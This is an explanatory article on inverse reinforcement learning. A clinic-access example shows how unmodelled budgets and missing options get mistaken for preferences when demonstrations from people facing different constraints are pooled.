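# Pooling demonstrations from people who face different feasible options

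## Rewards, demonstrations and what each person could have done

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people or other agents value from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the cost function behind an optimal control policy can be inferred from the policy. Economists took it up in the 1970s to estimate utility functions. Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to the review *Dynamic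 Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to obtain a reward that an artificial agent could then pursue.

Demonstrators are the people whose behaviour supplies the data. IRL typically assumes a single demonstrator who acts optimally. But Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that the data often come from many people with limited skill or resources. These people may want the same things and still behave differently.

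Suppose a district has two clinics. Clinic F is far away and good, and clinic N is nearby and poor. Everyone in the district prefers F to N by one unit of utility, with the trouble of the journey already counted in. F needs a car, however, and some people have none. A researcher feeds the visit records, and nothing else, into an IRL algorithm. Car owners turn up mostly at F, and everyone else turns up at N. If the algorithm treats both clinics as open to everyone, it will attribute the second pattern to a liking for N. A health authority that trusted the estimate would expect a new bus line to F to run empty, although by construction the people without cars would use it as readily as car owners drive. Ten more years of records would not help, since they would show the same visits. (Fitting one reward to both groups together distorts the estimate as well, by an amount that depends on how many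 people lack a car.)

### The decision process and the inverse problem

The standard description of someone who acts repeatedly in a changing situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states $s$ and a set of actions $a$;
- transition dynamics $T(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $r(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a unit of reward next month counts for 0.9 of a unit today.

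"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. The person aims for a policy with a high expected total discounted reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$.

The simplest version of the clinic example has one state, "due for a check-up", which recurs every month regardless of which clinic the person chose last time. The actions are F and N, with $r(F)=1$ and $r(N)=0$.

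An analyst with long enough records can estimate the policy and the dynamics by counting how often each action follows each state and which states result. Cao and colleagues therefore idealise the inverse problem as finding the reward when the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor are known. This sets aside the statistical error that comes from short records, so any remaining uncertainty would persist even with unlimited data.

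### Noisy choice

A person with a car who always took the better option would visit F every month, so the records would show that they prefer F but not by how much. Worse, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mention this in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* as one reason the problem is ill-posed.

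Much of the literature therefore assumes that people choose better actions more often but not always. Under the softmax rule,

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'\in A(s)}\exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is an action's immediate reward plus the discounted value $V$ of the next state, $A(s)$ is the set of available actions, and $\lambda$ is the noise level. As $\lambda$ falls towards zero, the person becomes certain to choose an action with the highest $Q(s,a)$, and as it rises, their choices become closer to uniformly random. The same policy results if the person maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy (the randomness) of their choices, which is why papers call such demonstrators "entropy-regularised".

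In the one-state clinic example the future is the same after either visit, so it cancels, and only the gap of one unit matters. With $\lambda=1$, a car owner chooses F with probability

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}}=\frac{2.718}{3.718}\approx 0.73.$$

A learner can recover the reward gap from these probabilities by taking the logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.73/0.27)$, which is about 1, the true gap. The noise makes the size of the preference measurable. It also lets the learner rule out the all-zero reward, under which F would get only half the visits.

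That measurement is only as accurate as the noise model. Doubling both the reward gap and $\lambda$ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the learner has to know $\lambda$ or fix it by convention. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) also caution that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or exactly softmax.

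### Why one demonstrator never fixes the reward

Even if people follow the softmax rule, $\lambda$ is known and data are unlimited, demonstrations don't fully determine the reward. Cao and colleagues use a counting argument to show how much remains undetermined. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $n \times k$ unknown entries. The choice probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n \times (k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ entries free, one for each state.

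Their first theorem describes the freedom exactly. Pick any function $v(s)$ whatever and set

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

This reward produces exactly the observed policy, with $v$ as its value function. Behaviour shows how the total value of one action compares with that of another, but not how that value is split between immediate and future rewards.

The rewards in this family differ from one another by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state (the "potential") and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

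$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along any sequence of states, the potential added at one step cancels against the potential subtracted at the next. Shaping therefore changes the discounted total only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the person started and not on what they did. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves optimal policies, and that no other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. For softmax demonstrators, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that shaping shifts every exponent in a given state by the same amount, so the shift cancels in the softmax formula.

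A two-state version of the clinic example shows how shaping can affect the interpretation of a reward. The person is either ill or well. Visiting F leaves them well next month, and visiting N leaves them ill. The true reward is still 1 for F and 0 for N in both states, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The shaping potential is $\Phi(\text{well})=-2$ and $\Phi(\text{ill})=0$.

| State and visit | True reward | Shaped reward |
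|---|---|---|
| Ill, visits F | 1 | −0.8 |
| Ill, visits N | 0 | 0 |
| Well, visits F | 1 | 1.2 |
| Well, visits N | 0 | 2 |

In the shaped column, N earns 0.8 more than F in either state. But going to F leads to being well next month, when each visit earns 2 units more than it would if the person were ill, and 2 units next month are worth 1.8 today. The net advantage of F is $1.8-0.8=1$, as before, and the person goes to F in 73% of months under both columns. The records therefore do not show whether the person likes F for itself or dislikes going there but goes for their health.

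The difference matters when the dynamics change. If N improved so that it too left everyone well, F's predicted share would still be 73% under the true reward, but 31% under the shaped one. Ng and colleagues defined the shaping term over transitions, so it adjusts to new dynamics and stays harmless in every environment. But many later theorems average over the next state to get a table of states and actions, like the one above, and the averaging builds the old dynamics into the numbers.

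*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. With a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, the data still determine the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in places the demonstrator never visits. In the one-state clinic example, the only ambiguity is a constant added to both F and N, and that constant affects nothing. Mistakes about taste in that example must therefore have another source, and the obvious candidate is a wrong account of people's options.

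### Where limits enter the mathematics

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) use "choice set" to mean everything a person could have done. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because they never noticed the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they prefer flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Choice sets can differ between people in several ways, and each changes a different part of the model.

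A budget caps total use of something. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with constrained MDPs, in which each action carries a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the person may choose only among policies that satisfy

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le b.$$

Suppose a trip to F uses one tank of fuel, a trip to N uses none, and a car owner can pay for fuel in half of the months. The left-hand side of the constraint is then the discount-weighted share of visits to F, and $b=0.5$. This person would like to go to F 73% of the time, so the constraint binds and they go 50% of the time. With $b=0.8$, they would still go 73% of the time. Because the cap applies to the average, both clinics remain possible every month, and the cap can't be detected from any single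 month.

Lack of access removes an option altogether. The sum in the softmax denominator runs over $A(s)$, which contains only N for a person without a car, so the formula gives N a probability of 1 whatever the reward. If the learner knows the option set, it should infer nothing about taste from these visits. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that demonstrations leave the reward of unreachable transitions completely undetermined. If the learner wrongly includes F, it counts each visit to N as a rejection of F, and nothing in the records would reveal the mistake. Freedman and colleagues observe that a learner can easily detect an error when someone picks an option it had thought impossible, but a person who lacks an option produces no such evidence. Shah and colleagues represent hard limits of this kind as forbidden states and give probability zero to any path that enters one.

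Limited ability can enter through the transition dynamics or the noise level. Suppose a car reaches F on only 60% of attempts and otherwise gets its owner no further than N. An attempt at F is then worth 0.6, and the owner makes one in about 65% of months and reaches F in 39%. A person with a sound car who chooses more erratically, with $\lambda=2$, visits F 62% of the time. Kim and colleagues assign each demonstrator a number $\epsilon$ instead of modelling the noise. This number is an upper limit on how far the demonstrator's expected total reward falls below that of the best policy in one common environment. Their framework therefore does not distinguish people who fall short because they have no car from people who fall short because of poor judgement.

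The five people below have the same reward and produce five different records.

| Person | What differs in the model | Share of visits at F |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable car, enough money | Nothing | 73% |
| Fuel money for half of the months | Threshold $b=0.5$ on expected cost | 50% |
| No car | F missing from the option set | 0% |
| Car that reaches F on 60% of attempts | Transition dynamics | 39% |
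| Reliable car, erratic choices | Noise level $\lambda=2$ | 62% |

### The premise of shared tastes

Pooling demonstrations from these five people means assuming that they share one reward function $r$, though their option sets, budgets, dynamics and noise levels may differ. This premise of shared tastes is a hypothesis in the main theorems on multiple demonstrators. Cao and colleagues assume two agents "who face the same reward function" under different dynamics or discount rates. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) likewise assume that all their experts act optimally for a single reward.

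Shah and colleagues assume the reverse, that people differ in their tastes but face the same constraints. In their simulations, one group of travellers prefers grass and another prefers rocks, and the same water blocks both. Their algorithm attributes differences in behaviour to taste, and options that nobody takes to constraints. Applied to the clinic records, it would mistake the lack of a car for a difference in taste, because only the people without cars never go to F.

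Visit records alone often cannot decide between the two starting points. The erratic driver in the last row could just as well be a steady chooser ($\lambda=1$) who prefers F by only half a unit, since the softmax formula gives 62% in both cases. The record of the person without a car is even less informative, because any taste fits a record in which N was the only option. A forecast that this person would take the bus to F rests entirely on the assumption that they want what car owners want. Checking that assumption requires evidence from outside these records, such as what people do after they get a car.

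## How a binding constraint looks like a taste

The car owner who can pay for fuel in only half of the months goes to clinic F half of the time. A learner that ignores the budget takes the log-odds of those visits, $\log(0.5/0.5)=0$, and concludes that the owner does not care which clinic they go to, when in fact they prefer F by one unit. The learner has inferred the true reward minus a penalty on fuel use that is just large enough to keep the owner within budget. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that constrained behaviour can always be described this way, provided that people's choices are noisy in the right way and their limits leave some slack.

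### From a limit to a price

The proof describes behaviour by its occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$, the discount-weighted share of time that a person spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Expected total reward is then proportional to $r\cdot\mu$, the sum of $r(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and expected costs are sums of the same form. Let $\Psi$ be a matrix with one column of costs for each limited thing, and let $b$ list the thresholds. The demonstrator solves

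$$\max_{\mu\in M}\; r\cdot\mu-f(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Psi^{\top}\mu\le b.$$

$M$ is the set of occupancy measures that the dynamics allow. The function $f$ is the regulariser, which penalises concentrating on a few actions. If $f$ is minus the entropy of the person's choices, the unconstrained solution is the softmax policy with $\lambda=1$. The result holds for any strictly convex $f$, meaning that a blend of two different behaviours always has a lower $f$ than the two have on average.

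The Lagrangian replaces each prohibition with a charge. It has a multiplier $\xi_i\ge 0$ for each limit, and the person pays $\xi_i$ for every unit of use above the threshold and earns it back for every unit below:

$$L(\mu,\xi)=r\cdot\mu-f(\mu)+\xi\cdot(b-\Psi^{\top}\mu)=(r-\Psi\xi)\cdot\mu-f(\mu)+\xi\cdot b.$$

The last term does not depend on what the person does. So for any fixed multipliers, maximising $L$ is an unconstrained problem with reward $r-\Psi\xi$.

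The objective is concave and the limits are linear. If some possible behaviour stays strictly below every threshold (Slater's condition), convex duality therefore guarantees multipliers $\xi^*$ for which the constrained optimum $\mu^*$ maximises $L$, with a multiplier of zero for any limit that $\mu^*$ does not reach. Because $f$ is strictly convex, $L$ has only one maximiser, which must be $\mu^*$. A person with reward $r$ and the limits then behaves exactly like a person with no limits and reward $r-\Psi\xi^*$, which is the apparent reward.

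The car owner's multiplier on fuel is 1. Someone with unlimited money who disliked the drive to F by one more unit would leave the same records, and so would someone who lost one unit of utility for each tank used.

### A capped action

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example with one state and two actions to illustrate the problem. Action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 2, but the demonstrator may take action 2 at most three quarters of the time. Without the cap, a softmax demonstrator would take action 2 with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or about 88%. The cap therefore binds, and the observed policy is $(1/4,\,3/4)$.

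A learner whose model omits the cap recovers a gap of $\log\frac{3/4}{1/4}=\log 3\approx 1.10$ between the actions. The true gap is 2, and the difference of 0.90 is the multiplier.

The table repeats the calculation for a milder and a stronger taste under the same cap.

| True gap | Share of action 2 with the cap | Apparent gap | Multiplier | Share of action 2 without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
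| 1 | 73% | 1.00 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 75% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 88% |
| 4 | 75% | 1.10 | 2.90 | 98% |

The demonstrator in the top row never reaches the cap, so the learner gets their taste right. The other two have very different tastes but identical records. The cap's multiplier differs between them because it depends on how much a person wants the limited thing as well as on how scarce it is. So no single correction added to everyone's estimate would undo the error. A penalty of 0.90 holds the middle demonstrator to taking action 2 in 75% of cases, but the bottom one would still take it in 96%.

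This argument depends on noise in the demonstrator's choices. Suppose the demonstrator with a gap of 2 always maximised reward and had no regulariser. The cap would again hold them to 75%. With a penalty instead of the cap, they would always take action 2 if the penalty was below 2 and never take it if the penalty was above 2. At exactly 2 the actions are worth the same, so every policy is optimal, including always taking action 2, which breaks the cap. So no apparent reward singles out the observed behaviour.

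Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that some constrained problems have only randomised solutions, whereas an unconstrained decision process always has a deterministic one. For those problems, any reward that ordinary IRL might return has optimal policies that violate the original constraints. They also show that when two demonstrators have different rewards and the same constraints, there may be no common penalty that explains both. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) construct a simple problem whose desired policy cannot be obtained from any linear combination of the rewards involved. The exact equivalence between a limit and a taste therefore depends on choosers being noisy. When choosers are perfectly consistent, ignoring a limit can lead to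 a reward that doesn't determine the behaviour it was inferred from.

### What a learner gains by knowing the limit

Telling the learner the cap reduces the problem but leaves a good deal of uncertainty. In the two-action example, every true gap of $\log 3$ or more leads to the same policy, since a stronger taste can't move the policy past the cap. A learner who knows the cap can therefore conclude only that the gap is at least $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

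Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the full set of rewards that fit. Call the apparent reward $\hat r$. For softmax demonstrators, the compatible rewards are

$$r=\hat r+(\text{potential shaping})+\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\xi_i\Psi_i,\qquad \xi_i\ge 0,$$

where a limit is active if the demonstrator uses exactly the permitted amount, and $\Psi_i$ is its column of costs. The sum at the end ranges over a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members.

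Running the duality argument backwards shows why every reward in the cone fits the observed behaviour. Suppose we add any non-negative multiple of an active cost to the apparent reward $\hat r$. Subtracting the same multiple in the Lagrangian recovers $\hat r$, for which the observed behaviour is optimal. The behaviour also uses up the limit exactly, so the Lagrangian's penalty term is zero. The behaviour is therefore optimal for the enlarged reward under the limit.

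With one demonstrator and no limits, Cao and colleagues' counting argument leaves one free number for each state. Each active limit can add one more, which can vary in only one direction. A limit adds none if its costs coincide with a shaping term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that identifiability up to potential shaping results from entropy regularisation and can fail under other regularisers or when constraints are present.

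The apparent reward is the tip of this cone, the weakest liking for the limited thing that is consistent with the records. For the car owner, a learner that accounts for the fuel budget can rule out a preference for N but cannot determine whether the preference for F is mild or desperate. If the learner ignores the budget, it reports zero, the lower end of that range, as though it were a measured value.

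Splitting the result of ordinary IRL into taste and the effect of the constraint requires information that the records do not contain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a version of this plan that aims to extract the constraint. The extraction needs the optimal multiplier, and finding that is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. The missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as a restriction on which features the reward may depend on. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a precise condition for such a restriction.

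### Lifting the limit in a gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from cell to cell, to test the effect of ignoring constraints. They inferred a constrained demonstrator's reward with and without the constraint in the model, using two classes of candidate reward functions. The method without the constraint can imitate the demonstrator perfectly only if the class contains the apparent reward $r-\Psi\xi^*$.

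They then lifted the limit and measured the return loss, which is how far a policy computed from the learned reward falls short of the best one under the true reward. Constrained inference had a loss near zero, while unconstrained inference did clearly worse with both classes of rewards.

The two-action example shows where such losses come from. Without the cap, the demonstrator would take action 2 88% of the time and earn 1.76 per decision on average. An agent that acts on the apparent reward still takes it only 75% of the time and earns 1.50, because it learned the effect of the cap as a weaker preference for action 2.

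An analyst who checked the fit beforehand would have found nothing wrong. The true reward with the cap and the apparent reward without it assign the same probability to every possible record, so comparing likelihoods cannot distinguish them. Testing on held-back data doesn't help either, because those records come from the same person under the same limit. Even a new, tighter limit can fail to expose the mistake. If the car owner had fuel money in only 40% of months, a learner that modelled the owner as indifferent, and was given the new limit, would correctly predict visits to F 40% of the time. The error appears only when the limit loosens, which is when a planner considering a new bus line or a fuel subsidy most needs the forecast.

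The near-zero loss of constrained inference shows that modelling the limit can be enough, but because of the cone, it may not be. In the two-action example, a learner that knew the cap could settle on any gap from 1.10 upwards, so its forecast for behaviour without the cap could be anything from 75% to nearly 100%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward is sure to carry over to all new dynamics and constraints only if the learner knows it up to a constant. More recent work on transfer, such as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), covers changes in dynamics but not limits.

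### When the option is missing altogether

A budget lowers the apparent reward of the limited option by a finite amount, but no finite amount can account for the choices of a person without a car. The reason is clear if a car owner's fuel budget is cut little by little. When the owner can afford F in 10% of months, the apparent gap between F and N is $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2. At 1% it is −4.6 and at 0.1% it is −6.9, although the true gap is +1 throughout. As the percentage approaches zero, which is where the person without a car starts, the apparent gap falls toward minus infinity.

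The duality theorem fails at the same point. Slater's condition requires some behaviour that uses strictly less than the permitted amount, which is impossible when the permitted amount of fuel is zero. The underlying reason is that the slope of entropy becomes infinite as the probability of an action approaches zero. Giving an unused action even a small probability therefore adds so much entropy that no finite dislike can make a softmax chooser avoid it entirely.

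Learning algorithms still return a number, because they work with finite records and usually restrict the size of rewards. Suppose a learner believes that the person without a car could have gone to F, and starts from a normal prior on the gap with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After ten years of monthly visits to N, the learner's most probable value for the gap is −3.5, and after twenty years it is −4.1. The estimate depends on the length of the record and the strength of the prior, not on the person's taste.

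Even when a finite penalty explains the behaviour, it is an unreliable stand-in for a prohibition. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two paths. One is worth 2 and crosses a forbidden state, and the other is worth 1 and avoids it. The demonstrator takes the permitted path. A learner that knows these values but not the prohibition can explain the choice by a penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state, which reduces the first path's value to 0.5. If the values then change to 2.5 and 0.5, the forbidden path is worth 1 after the penalty, so an agent trained on the corrected reward takes it.

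Yue and colleagues found the same failure in four simulated gridworlds. To create the new environments, they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the rate of random moves from 5% to 10%. Agents that relied on learned penalties then entered forbidden cells, while agents that had learned explicit constraints came to avoid those cells. Learning penalties did require less data, with a bound on the number of samples that was lower by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.9$.

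In the clinic problem, by contrast, the taste stays fixed and the prohibition goes away. But in both cases, the learned reward includes a fact about the old circumstances. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate preferences from constraints by combining a simple reward with hard constraints on states, actions or features. Their algorithm adds, one at a time, the constraint that best explains the observed behaviour, and they tested it on simulated agents and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. However, it needs a nominal reward function from the start, which for the clinic records would mean specifying in advance that people without cars prefer F.

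## What happens when constrained and unconstrained people are averaged

Suppose the district's visit records do not show who owns a car. The researcher fits one reward to everybody, as if both clinics were open to all. Car owners go to F in 73% of months and the others never do. If a share $c$ of the district has no car and everyone makes one visit a month, the pooled share of visits at F is

$$q=(1-c)\times 0.731.$$

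With $c=0.5$ this is 0.366. The learner takes the log-odds, $\log(0.366/0.634)$, and estimates a gap of −0.55, which means that people in the district prefer N by 0.55 units, when in fact they all prefer F by one unit.

| Share without a car | Visits at F | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 58% | 0.34 |
| 31.6% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 37% | −0.55 |
| 80% | 15% | −1.76 |

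The sign flips once $c$ passes about 0.32. For a true gap of $g$ instead of 1, the fitted gap is

$$\hat g=g+\log(1-c)-\log(1+c\,e^{g}),$$

and the sign flips at $c=(1-e^{-g})/2$. A stronger taste for F raises this threshold, but never as far as one half. Once half of the district has no car, the pooled estimate favours N however much everyone wants F. Even a small minority without cars puts a ceiling on the estimate. At $c=0.1$, at least a tenth of all visits go to N, so the fitted gap stays below $\log 9$, or about 2.2, even if car owners never go anywhere but F.

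Budgets can also reverse the sign of the fitted gap. If everyone has a car but half of the drivers can pay for fuel in only 20% of months, the pooled share at F is 47% and the fitted gap is −0.14.

### More records, same error

The estimated gap has the wrong sign, and adding more people narrows the confidence interval around it. With one visit from each of 100 people, half of them without cars, a typical 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.96 to −0.14. With 10,000 people, it runs from −0.59 to −0.51.

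More data can even make a learner's performance worse. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave a robot arm one demonstration and then ten preferences. One learner had no representation of a feature that mattered to the task. Its performance fell as the preferences came in, because it interpreted them as information about the two features it represented. That learner was wrong about features rather than options, but the problem is the same because no amount of feedback can correct an assumption that the learner treats as fixed.

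If the records carry names, repeated visits by the same people would at least show that a single gap does not fit everyone. If everyone had a gap of −0.55, fewer than one person in 200 would go a whole year without visiting F, but half of the district does. The researcher still cannot tell from this whether those people lack a car or dislike F.

The softmax rule encourages the second reading. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that economists derive the rule by assuming that people act on private circumstances the analyst cannot see, which they model as random shocks to preferences that change each period. Not having a car is also a private circumstance, but it affects what the person can do and may last for years.

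### What the pooled estimate describes

The pooled estimate describes average behaviour in the district under the present mix of limits. It reproduces the 37% share at F exactly, which is enough for a clinic manager ordering next year's vaccines, as long as car ownership stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the aim is only to copy what someone does, the inferred reward need not match what they want.

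If car ownership rose from 50% to 70%, F's share of visits would rise to 51% and the fitted gap would go from −0.55 to +0.05, even though nobody's taste had changed. A researcher who compared the two estimates would wrongly report that the district had come to prefer F.

A bus line that gave everyone access to F would raise F's share of visits to 73%. The pooled model predicts no change, because it already assumes everyone can reach F. In a district of 1,000 people, a planner using the model would prepare for 366 visits a month to F and get 731. An authority using it to choose a single clinic to keep, with free buses to it, would keep N, even though F would get most of the visits if everyone could reach both.

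Summaries of behaviour can support some forecasts of this kind if past policies varied enough, for instance if the district had a bus for a few years. Where there is no such history, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues for estimating preferences. It gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so economists who wanted to forecast the effects of a cut had to estimate what car buyers wanted. That is a good reason to infer a reward, but a pooled reward that mixes people's limits with their preferences can't support these forecasts.

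### When pooling is harmless

Limits that do not bind, such as fuel money for 80% of months, cause no error, so the learner can ignore them.

Pooling is also safe if the learner knows what each person could have done. The records of people without cars then have no influence on the estimate, and the car owners' records give a gap of 1. The error in the clinic example therefore comes from assuming that everyone has the same options, not from assuming that they share a reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes a similar separation for people's attention. Its method collects some demonstrations without guidance and others after directing the person to features they had neglected. It fits one reward to both sets but a separate model of attention to each.

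Some comparisons survive even without a record of who had which options. Add a third clinic, M, which everyone can reach and values at half a unit more than N. Under the softmax rule, the ratio of visits to M and N depends only on those two clinics. It is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, among car owners and among everyone else, so it is 1.65 in the pooled records too. The learner gets the taste for M over N right and goes wrong only about F. (This requires that a visit has no effect on later months, since a missing option could otherwise change the value of the future differently for different people.)

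All these cases assume that tastes are the same across groups. If the people who care most about F are the ones who buy cars, the car owners' records will overstate how much the rest of the district wants it. Tomlinson and Ugander call this choice set confounding and demonstrate it in widely used datasets (*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, 2021).

Differences in noise are less harmful than differences in access. A group with equal numbers of steady ($\lambda=1$) and erratic ($\lambda=2$) car owners visits F 68% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 0.74. This estimate is too small, but it can't have the wrong sign, because each person chooses the better clinic more often. Skalse and Abate report that a learner that assumes the wrong $\lambda$ for a single softmax demonstrator still recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly.

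They found no such tolerance for errors in the transition dynamics. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies alike. If the learner's model of the dynamics is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. A missing car causes this type of error if the learner's model predicts that a person who sets out for F will get there, when in fact they always end up at N.

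This is a worst-case result. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that tiny errors in the model of a person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. But it identifies a condition under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, and in its experiments more accurate models consistently gave more accurate rewards. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear whether the condition holds in typical problems.

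In the clinic example, a rough figure for car ownership would be enough to establish that people prefer F, though not by how much. Suppose 50% of people have no car, but a learner puts the share at 40%. It divides the pooled share of 0.366 by 0.6, its estimate of the share with cars, and then estimates a gap of 0.44, which is too small but has the right sign. If it puts the share without cars at 60%, it estimates a gap of 2.36, which is too large.

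### Wrong guesses about what people could have done

Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this sort of error, which they call choice set misspecification, one person at a time. In their simulations, a person and a robot share a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in the bottom right corner and lava elsewhere. The person picks the best route from a limited set, according to a reward that depends on the lava, the goal and the time taken. The robot sees this route and infers the reward twice, once using the person's real option set and once using a wrong one. It then plans a route from each inferred reward.

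Regret is the true reward that the robot loses by using the wrong set. It can be negative, because even the right set leaves the robot uncertain, and a wrong one sometimes happens to produce a better plan.

The study sorts errors into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person had the best option across both sets, and B if only the robot's set contained it. The number is 1 if the robot's set is too small, 2 if it is too large, and 3 if it both omits options the person had and includes options the person lacked. B1 cannot occur, because a set that is only too small contains nothing the person lacked. The table matches each class to a case from the clinic example.

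| Class | Clinic counterpart | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A driver goes to F. The learner does not know about a worse clinic that was also open to the driver. | 0.04 |
| A2 | A driver goes to F. The learner wrongly thinks that a worse clinic was also open to the driver. | −0.04 |
| A3 | A driver goes to F. The learner misses one worse clinic and wrongly includes another. | −0.001 |
| B2 | A person without a car goes to N. The learner thinks that F was possible. | 0.228 |
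| B3 | A person without a car goes to N instead of a village healer. The learner thinks that F was possible and has never heard of the healer. | 2.059 |

B3 can mislead the learner so badly because the person's choice may be the worst option the learner considers. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the person had only two routes, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. The B3 robot did not consider the rejected route. All the alternatives it did consider were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person was seeking out lava and long journeys, the opposite of the truth. The B2 robot did consider the rejected route. It correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but wrongly inferred that the person enjoyed long journeys.

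Knowing about the rejected options helps only if the person had options to reject. Freedman and colleagues note that in B2 the learner's set always contains an option worse than the chosen one, as long as the person had more than one to choose from. The person without a car had only N. This case belongs to B2, but N is the worst option in the learner's set, so the learner draws the reversed conclusion that is otherwise typical of B3.

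The averages come from 24 runs per class, six in each of four gridworlds, and they are unreliable. Median regret was zero in every class. The worst B3 run had a regret of 24.7, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2, and this one run accounts for half of the B3 mean. The published spreads imply standard errors of about 0.13 for B2 and 1.3 for B3, so neither mean is significantly different from zero at the usual 5% level. The reasoning about worst options supports ranking B3 above B2 better than the averages do.

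In a fifth gridworld, a plausible human habit limited the simulated person's options, instead of random selection. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an ending. The robot's model of what the person had considered wrongly included a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The regret was 0.666. The person could physically have taken the better route but never thought of it, and the robot made the same mistake as it would have if a wall had blocked the way.

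### Is it safer to assume that people had many options?

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two option sets, X and Y. If the person has X and the learner assumes Y, the regret is the return from inference with X minus the return from inference with Y. If the person has Y and the learner assumes X, the subtraction is reversed, so the regret has the same size but the opposite sign. When both situations are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

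Partly on this basis, the study suggests that designers should err towards large option sets. A larger set makes B3 less likely and A2, where mean regret was slightly negative, more likely. But the benefit in A2 was 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.10, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

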